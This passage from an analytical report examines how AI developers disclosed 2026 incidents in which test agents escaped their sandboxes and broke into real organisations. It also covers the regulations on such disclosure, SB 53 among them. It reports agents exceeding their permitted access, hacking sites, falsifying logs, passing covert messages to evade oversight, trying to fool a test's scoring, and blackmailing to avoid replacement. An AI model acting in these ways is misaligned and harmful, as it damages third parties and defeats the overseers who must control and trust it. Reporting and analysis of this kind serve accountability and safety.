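Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence because its intrusions had gone unnoticed. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. It found signs of trouble that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three intrusions, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had detected the intrusion.

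In each case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise, and got into a database.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then broke into a security company with credentials stolen from one of them.
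- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic wrote that it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It admitted that it and Irregular could have examined the records more thoroughly earlier. Some of the intrusions dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search for intrusions as well as publish them, so this case counts as a practice change on the scale used for earlier cases.

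The post also made Anthropic look better than OpenAI. After commending OpenAI for publishing, Anthropic listed four differences between their incidents. It said it had found its own intrusions before the victims did. It also said its models had reached the internet through an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown software flaw to do so. It described the cause as closer to an operational mistake than to a fault in the models' behaviour, and said its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real.

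In early September Anthropic published a longer assessment that weakened the last two points. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but it had ignored considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that the research model's decision to stop "may have been a lucky outcome", since it continued the attack in most re-runs.

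Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk. In July the company had mentioned access to several hundred rows of data but no deletion. It attributed its earlier overconfidence partly to its wish to disclose quickly, which is believable because it had published six days after finding the intrusions. It also had a reason to correct its account before METR, which had agreed to investigate, read the same transcripts.

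While assembling records in August for the planned METR investigation, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial filter flagged, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious. That result depends on how reliable Claude's review was. In a separate test, one of Anthropic's new AI monitors missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The large scan, however, found all four known cases.

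Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can compare at least one of its accounts with the underlying record.

### Irregular, Meta and Google

After Anthropic named Irregular in its July post, reporters knew which firm to ask, and Irregular's other clients could expect questions too.

Anthropic had told Irregular about the intrusions on 27 July. According to OpenAI, Irregular notified it two days later that an OpenAI model had also reached the internet in a misconfigured test. That model compromised a website that had the same name as the fictional target. OpenAI disclosed the case in a post that also covered activity the UK AI Security Institute had detected in its own tests on 28 July. In the first week of August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had also been involved in an incident at Irregular.

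On 7 August Martin (2026) reported, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that a spokesperson for the firm would not say whether the three known companies were the only clients affected. The spokesperson said that an investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". They also said there were "no current open issues", but wouldn't say whether that meant misconfigured tests or undisclosed intrusions. Irregular did not reply when Martin asked whether it was investigating further incidents.

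On the scale used for other cases, this counts as a statement that leaves the question unanswered. Irregular may have had a defensible reason for not answering, because a testing firm could easily owe its clients confidentiality. It also sells to AI developers, not the public, so it may have had more to lose from naming a client than from an unfavourable article. But confidentiality wouldn't have stopped an affected client from coming forward.

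Google acknowledged its case in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported on a test in May. On 30 July, Anthropic had publicly encouraged other developers to search their records. Google might have been slow to search, or it might have already known about the case and still been investigating it. According to Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents*, most of the known incidents had become public only weeks or months after they occurred.

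### What OpenAI's first account left out

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation. The two reports differed from OpenAI's first account in several ways.

| Subject | OpenAI, 21 July | Reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's security team found the activity "internally"; Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems | OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week afterwards |
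| Scale | "A combination of OpenAI models" | About 700 agents, coordinating through a shared message board |
| Motive | To obtain the answers to a hacking test | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it |
| Concealment | Not mentioned | Agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions |
| Earlier signs | Not mentioned | OpenAI had missed signals that could have led it to respond sooner |

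The sentence about detection was the most misleading. OpenAI's staff did find suspicious activity on their own network, and the company credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack at its end. But OpenAI noticed its agents' attack six days after Hugging Face had shut them out, while a reader of the first account would probably have assumed that it caught them during the attack or soon after. The press corrected that impression before OpenAI did. By the end of July, Daily Sabah had carried a Reuters story citing the agency's earlier report that OpenAI caught the attack only well after Hugging Face contained it.

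OpenAI had also left out important earlier events. According to Willison's timeline, its agents had been leaving messages for each other in a shared software store since May. In early July their activity overloaded the store and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages and closed the flaw the agents had used, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. OpenAI may not have connected these events with the Hugging Face breach by 21 July. It described them at Black Hat on 5 August, three weeks before its written report. When that report came out, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed warnings.

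The mistake about the agents' motive looks more innocent. Fortune (2026) still described the agents as looking for answers after Hugging Face published its own technical account. Only a close reading of the agents' reasoning showed that they could already produce answers and were worried that the scoring program would catch them cheating.

On 28 July, OpenAI corrected and added to its first statement. It wrote that the "pre-release model" it had mentioned was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other companies' services during the attack, and a few more in other tests.

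Even the August report omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI didn't answer Forlini's question about them. She also found the report less technical than Hugging Face's shorter one, which contained code and evidence from its systems. A security specialist could therefore check more of Hugging Face's account than of OpenAI's.

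### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the limits of their work. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in detail. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

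OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and about 285 transcripts. The investigators noted in their drafts what evidence was missing, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time with a much larger set of transcripts. The extra material changed the findings. The investigators had first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. The fuller records showed that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. The investigators' plan to publish the limitations of their evidence gave OpenAI a reason to fill the gaps, though it might have supplied the records anyway.

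These records let the investigators count the agents, trace how the attack spread and quote some of the reasoning behind it. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all the examples they found were small experiments. They also described agents that joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their assigned task.

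Much else was off limits or out of reach:

- the agents' misbehaviour during training from May onwards, and their further break-ins on OpenAI's own network after 13 July;
- whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs;
- the main model in the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and locked away;
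- whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own explanation of why its monitoring failed for a week, which is probably the most embarrassing question for the company.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The length of the transcripts also limited the investigation, because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes that took some time to notice.

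This is still much more than outsiders had learned about any earlier incident at an AI company, and named people outside OpenAI vouch for it. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. Five weeks later OpenAI dismissed Korbak, its contact for the inquiry. Anthropic signed a broader agreement with METR after the OpenAI report. It runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions and lets employees share confidential information.

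### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by models. The incidents, many of which had not become public, included getting around safeguards and hijacking websites.

The sources' figure of tens of thousands counts incidents much milder than the one involving Hugging Face. It includes failed attempts, and some of the incidents come from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have harmed anyone. Axios also pointed out that companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's newest model, Opus 5.5, tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one test, which it could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000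 incidents. Anthropic's figure of four intrusions and the sources' figure can both be accurate because they count different things.

No company could usefully write a report on every failed escape, so someone has to decide which incidents matter. So far, the companies have decided for themselves. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies systematically log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

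OpenAI's choices about what to disclose already looked questionable. In early September a report by outside researchers, covered by Reuters, described thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a test. Volunteers began looking for similar activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites but hadn't linked most of it to any company. Fortune (2026) described one find at Vanderbilt University, where a public statistics page had exposed a user's access key. At that point OpenAI acknowledged only the German wiki activity, and it promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, thought OpenAI should have reported the wiki activity immediately.

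More disclosures followed later that month from OpenAI, outside researchers and the press, including 53 leaked images from ChatGPT users and a breach of an Australian government website. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had been slower than it would have liked. In the fuller statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, he said the company was weighing transparency against the need to understand an enormous volume of logs and work with affected organisations. His argument has some support, because Anthropic published its July post within a week and had to retract part of it. But a company can announce an intrusion before it is certain of the details. Hugging Face did so within days, before it knew who had attacked it.

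### Did one disclosure set a norm?

A hopeful interpretation is that OpenAI's disclosure made its rivals feel obliged to disclose their own incidents. Anthropic's conduct fits this interpretation best. It searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its own, found intrusions that the victims had missed, and published them before any known press inquiry. It could have told only the victims. When it found a fourth case, it published that too.

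The less flattering reading is that companies disclosed what was likely to come out anyway. This explains Google's admission and OpenAI's first one better than a norm does, because in both cases someone else had already made the incident public. It probably explains Meta's as well, since Anthropic had already pointed reporters to Irregular. It may also explain part of Anthropic's, because by 30 July staff at Anthropic and Irregular and two of the victims knew about the intrusions, and any of them might have talked. METR was also collecting such cases and had recently documented dozens across all the major AI companies.

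OpenAI and Anthropic may also have had a financial reason to disclose. Both were planning to list their shares, according to Daily Sabah, and investors could have sued if a concealed break-in had come to light after the listing. None of the companies has mentioned this as a reason.

Neither reading fully explains how the disclosures spread. Anthropic's search led it to notify Irregular, and two days later Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case. Word of the problem passed from one client to another through a shared supplier, regardless of each company's attitude to openness. This suggests that one company's disclosure is most useful when it identifies the cause precisely enough for others to look for the same fault. If Anthropic had blamed an unnamed partner, Meta would have faced less pressure to confirm anything.

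It is hard to use companies that disclosed nothing as a comparison group, because outsiders can't tell whether they had no intrusions, didn't look for any or kept quiet. Jeffrey Ladish, director of Palisade Research, told Reuters he suspected that a range of leading companies had further cases they had not detected or disclosed. Elon Musk responded to Anthropic's news by predicting that such incidents would happen frequently, but in the remark Reuters quoted he did not mention any search of his own company's tests.

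On this evidence, the prospect of exposure explains more of the summer's disclosures than a norm of disclosure does. Anthropic is the main exception, but one company's behaviour over two months is not enough to establish a norm. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by their models. If those reports include serious incidents that no outsider had found, a norm will become a more plausible explanation.

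### Whether openness is punished

Some people worry that this kind of attention discourages companies from disclosing problems. They usually cite Anthropic's May 2025 report that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being replaced. The report led to alarming headlines about Anthropic, although the company had found the behaviour itself and nobody had been harmed. If the public can't tell whether a company has a worse model or just a more honest report, every company benefits from publishing less.

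In a footnote to its report, METR wrote that it was "consciously aware" that its findings might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. This influenced its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves credit for disclosing this influence. But the report's tone is probably somewhat gentler towards OpenAI than it would have been if METR never needed a company's cooperation again.

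The argument is strongest for findings like the blackmail test, which have no victim and which a company could keep to itself without anyone noticing. It is weaker for break-ins. Hugging Face would have kept looking for its attacker whatever OpenAI did, and silence would have made the eventual story worse. Companies can also be criticized for staying silent once reporters know what to ask, as Irregular was when its refusal became a headline.

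The reaction in 2025 also didn't stop Anthropic from publishing unflattering results. The 1.5% escape rate comes from its own safety report on Opus 5.5, released the same week Axios published its story. Axios set the figure beside accounts of real intrusions, which could make a company regret publishing it. But Axios also explained that the test could not be solved without escaping, and Asianet Newsable kept that explanation when it repeated the figure. However, Anthropic's decision to keep publishing can't show how much other developers have decided to withhold.

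A more cynical charge is that the companies were advertising. An AI that breaks out of its test environment and hacks a well-known company is dangerous but also evidently powerful, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell powerful models. OpenAI's first account gives this charge some support. In it, OpenAI called the attack "unprecedented", emphasised its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of how well recent models perform in long hacking tests, and ended by inviting security teams to apply for access to the models. Anthropic stressed in its first account that its newest model had behaved best.

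A desire for publicity doesn't explain what the companies added later. OpenAI had nothing to gain commercially from admitting that it overlooked a week of intrusions, and neither did Anthropic from admitting that its newest model may have stopped by luck. Both companies' accounts became more embarrassing as they became more detailed. But the flattering versions came out first, when the news was fresh, and many readers probably never saw the corrections.

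## Intrusions the public learned of late

Critics could find fault with OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack because they could read it. Three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The Australian government hadn't noticed, and OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records only in August, so nobody had known to ask about it. The public can't press a company about an intrusion like this until the company tells somebody.

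### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the model lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about four and five in the morning on 19 June (still 18 June in California), it turned to a website where Services Australia publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It got the server to carry out its instructions without a password, and read files that weren't public. The site holds totals, not individual claims, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw any patient's records.

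The public heard about this 97 days later. The table divides up the delay, using Australian dates.

| What had to happen | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the intrusion internally | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The Prime Minister tells the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

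OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August and may have found it a little earlier, so the first figure could be too high and the second too low.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have concealed the intrusion during the first 54 days. It found the intrusion in a review of billions of test and training runs, which it began because of the Hugging Face attack and might never have done otherwise.

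OpenAI's conduct over the next 29 days is much harder to defend. It knew that its agent had got into a government's computers, but took at least four weeks to tell that government. When Anthropic found its own intrusions in July, it began notifying the victims within four days.

Australian officials were responsible for part of the remaining two-week delay. OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, and the agency didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials didn't hear about it for another four days. Government staff also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it to reporters in New York. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health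 portal* (2026) reports his complaint that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", but also his promise to look into why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

During these two weeks, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the policy behind its regular reports on unexpected behaviour, along with the first six cases. It did not reveal the Medicare intrusion, which it had known about for at least five weeks. There was a good reason not to, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before and other hackers could have used it. The six cases did not include the worst behaviour OpenAI had found, though OpenAI said they were only an initial set, as The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* noted.

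### What OpenAI told the agency

The email of 10 September became public because the Australian broadcaster ABC News obtained it. In it, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and said that one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. The email also said that the model had used the flaw to read files and create a small test file on the server, but a busy reader could easily have taken it for a routine tip about a bug. Services Australia's head of information security told colleagues that his team was investigating "a potential vulnerability", which sounds less alarming than a break-in.

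OpenAI also wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". Eighteen days later, however, it said that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI may have learned more in between, or it may have meant different kinds of credentials. If the email was simply wrong, that weakens OpenAI's later explanation that it delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first.

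### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026) and named three more Australian organisations whose systems its models had accessed: the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. It also promised tighter network restrictions, more monitoring, technical help for the agencies and an Australian task force with independent experts.

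The timing is good evidence that public criticism produced the apology. OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion for almost seven weeks but apologised publicly only after Albanese criticised it. By then it had also agreed to send Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a parliamentary inquiry on AI, so it had reason to apologise before the questioning began.

Kwon appeared before the committee in Sydney on 6 October. He opened with another apology and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". Much of what he said repeated the company's post, but he also gave some new information in answer to the committee's questions.

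- Kwon explained the month of silence. OpenAI had wanted more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected, and he said it had learned that it is better to give notice with partial information.
- He explained why nobody had called a minister. Staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts.
- He agreed that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email.
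- He said OpenAI had found no further incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Eleven days earlier, it had put the number at "dozens". OpenAI was still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, and said it was spending more than $500,000 a day using its models to read through about 50 petabytes of data. Kwon's assurance about Australia therefore covered only what the company had found so far.

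In his most useful answer, Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, and that an alarm went off if one used the internet in a way it wasn't meant to. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his example, that OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack the week before, within 48 hours. That is far quicker than 29 days, and the state government could confirm or deny it. But the example also seems to mean that OpenAI's agents were still breaking into websites more than two months after the Hugging Face attack.

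Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that the company had searched its transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The committee had no means of checking this, but it could compare the two companies' answers to the same question on the same day. That is difficult when companies choose when to make their statements.

Sam Altman declined to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* points out that his presence would have attracted more coverage. Kwon was senior enough to answer for the company, so Altman's absence probably reduced publicity more than it limited what the committee learned.

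The detailed timeline came out later, on 23 November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, had requested the government's correspondence. The documents embarrassed the government as well as OpenAI, because they confirmed how slowly the warning had been passed along within the government in Canberra.

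### American government websites

On 25 September, two days after Albanese spoke in New York, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly, though less seriously, on US government websites over the summer. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes agents that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, which programs use to request data, but gathered only public information. Both agencies said they had found no harm.

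OpenAI gave only the season of the incidents, so outsiders can't calculate the exact delay. If the incidents happened between June 1 and August 31, the public learned of them 25 to 116 days later. OpenAI also didn't say when it found them, so it's unclear how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow disclosure.

Transluce, one of the evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November, reported after a separate investigation that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, a Russian-language article based on Associated Press reporting, adds that Transluce found more unauthorised activity on sites belonging to the Justice and Commerce departments and five states. Transluce couldn't trace all of it to OpenAI. Such attempts can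 leave evidence on the websites that agents visit, so outsiders can sometimes detect them without the company's help, but may not be able to prove whose agents were responsible.

Albanese's announcement may have led OpenAI to disclose sooner, but there are other explanations. The company had already begun notifying the affected organisations, any of which could have gone public, as Australia had. It had also promised nine days earlier to report this kind of behaviour. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. That is a substantial change in practice, but we can't conclude from the timing that the disclosure or the reaction to it caused the pause.

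### What a parliament can get that a reporter can't

Reporters who ask companies for details often get no answer. After the disclosure of 25 September, the trade publication MeriTalk asked OpenAI which organisations it had notified and what had happened to them. OpenAI did not respond, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The company's policy was to withhold names where necessary to protect the organisations, and to let them decide whether to go public. Withholding names is sensible while a flaw remains unfixed, but if the victim also prefers to keep quiet, the public may never hear about it.

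Reporters did much better when they had another source. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the US departments, and ABC News got the email to Services Australia. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the agents on the German wiki and had chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI then said the activity wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It promised disclosure rules the day after outside researchers published their findings (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026) and released them 11 days later. Researchers and reporters therefore prompted OpenAI to adopt a new disclosure policy before any parliament had questioned it about the Medicare breach.

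The Australian committee could get a senior executive to explain the company's decisions in public and answer follow-up questions. People are more likely to notice a witness avoiding a question at a hearing than a company ignoring a reporter's email. Parliament could also get documents, though the ones Payman obtained were the government's, not OpenAI's. They are good evidence of when the warning arrived and what officials did with it, but weaker evidence of what happened inside the company. They also took two months to appear.

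We can't attribute all of this to reputation. Australia was considering whether the breach had broken the law and whether to make companies report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. A company that expects regulation has reason to cooperate with the people who will write it, even if it cares little about its reputation.

Some evidence may also have been shared privately. In its first email, OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, and Australia's signals intelligence agency helped with the forensic investigation. Those investigators could have learned things that the committee and the press did not. By contrast, METR and Redwood Research published their own account of the Hugging Face attack after reading the agents' transcripts.

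The hearing and the coverage depended on OpenAI's email. If Kwon was right that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, OpenAI could have avoided the scandal by saying nothing. OpenAI deserved criticism for its delay and for the inbox it chose, but a company that found a similar intrusion and told nobody might never have faced any.

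## What disclosure law adds to public pressure

The Australian committee could question OpenAI about the Medicare breach only because OpenAI had chosen to report it. Since 1 January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required AI developers to publish some safety information and to give the state additional information confidentially. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced models. The table is based on the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

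| What the law requires | Whom it binds | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework, which the company must follow and review every year | Large developers | The public |
| Any important change to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| A report before or at the release of a new or substantially changed model | All covered developers, but only large ones must summarise risk assessments | The public |
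| A summary of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| A report on any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it | All covered developers | The same office |
| Protection for staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law | All covered developers | The attorney general, federal authorities or managers |

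The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The public sees roughly what critics had been demanding since 2023. The confidential material is exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the state must publish anonymised totals of incidents and staff reports. Companies may redact parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they generally must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

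### Loopholes that SB 53 closed or left open

Google delayed its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was "experimental". SB 53 exempts a release only if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could still make Google's argument, but it would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use for free. OpenAI refused to publish a report on GPT-4.1 because it didn't consider it a frontier model. SB 53 replaces that judgement with a computing threshold, although outsiders can't easily check how much computing a model took.

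The rules on incidents have much larger gaps. Three of the four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under the fourth, because some of the agents tried to falsify records of what they had done. The Medicare breach probably would not qualify. Even when an incident qualifies, the 15 days for reporting it start only when the company discovers it, and the law doesn't require the company to tell the victim or the public.

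The protection for staff is also narrow. It applies to employees whose work concerns the risk of critical incidents, and covers what they tell the authorities, their managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover what they tell journalists or outside evaluators, so it would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers. But if an employee is fired after going to the attorney general and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

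The fine for a violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to face it. Bad publicity about the violation could easily cost the company more.

Lawmakers wrote in the act that publishing a framework was already standard practice among the major developers, so the law added few new kinds of public document for most of these companies. It mainly made it harder for them to stop publishing, and gave the state information that no one had obtained through criticism. xAI's updated framework is the clearest case of a company adjusting a document to the law.

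SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and gives reasons. The law may also encourage vaguer promises, as it perhaps did at xAI.

### Rules in Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They provide more information to regulators than to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to describe how they use a model to develop and oversee other models, but finds that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what the public should learn about internal use. The EU also requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Allmendinger and colleagues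 note that providers don't have to report them to the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315. Its main difference, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is that it requires independent third-party audits. These audits could matter more than another published document, because auditors can see evidence that the public can't. How much outsiders learn will depend on what the auditors are allowed to publish, as it did with the evaluators OpenAI hired.

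### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as "High" risk for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

OpenAI's safety framework called for extra safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had noticed xAI's missed deadline, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and SB 53 now made that illegal.

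*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The company conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", but said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning that it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

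The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't rule out this autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced model had already scored highest in the world on tests of completing tasks alone. It also thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI couldn't show that the model was a high cybersecurity risk, but treated it as one to be safe. It couldn't measure autonomy properly either, but there it assumed the more convenient answer. OpenAI may still have read its framework correctly. Under SB 53, a company has a defence for a misleading statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law gives no such defence for breaking the framework itself, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

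Only the attorney general can bring that case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. So The Midas Project got a statement from OpenAI, as critics often had before SB 53, but no sign of whether the state would act. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, describe it honestly, and either follow it or change it.

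The dispute came up again after the Hugging Face attack, when experts told Fortune (2026) they doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models used inside the company. The attack involved a different model, so it doesn't prove the Midas Project right about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it makes the dispute seem less like one over wording.

### California's subpoena and lawsuit

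At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry that already included a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. Unlike a reporter, the state can compel OpenAI to answer, but what OpenAI gives the state may stay confidential for a long time.

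Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both types of claim are much older than SB 53, and California could have brought them without it, so the suit is weak evidence that the new law is being enforced.

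The case is better evidence that publicity can lead to legal action, because Bonta went to court only after both companies and the outside investigators had published their accounts of the attack. Other states have asked for more than a fine. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* mentions eight that are suing OpenAI to stop further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. SB 53 provides only for fines when a developer breaks its framework or fails to report.

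These suits could also make companies more reluctant to disclose. States are suing over an attack that an AI company publicly admitted, and SB 53 doesn't protect companies that volunteer information. A company that finds an intrusion nobody else has noticed now has a stronger reason to report only what the law requires.

### What large companies tell investors

Securities law also requires companies to disclose information, and they can be liable for misleading investors. Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that these required disclosures, and what large companies publish voluntarily, reveal little about the risks that worry AI safety researchers.

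Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies to match them with AI incidents. They used AI models to sort the filings and incidents into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand.

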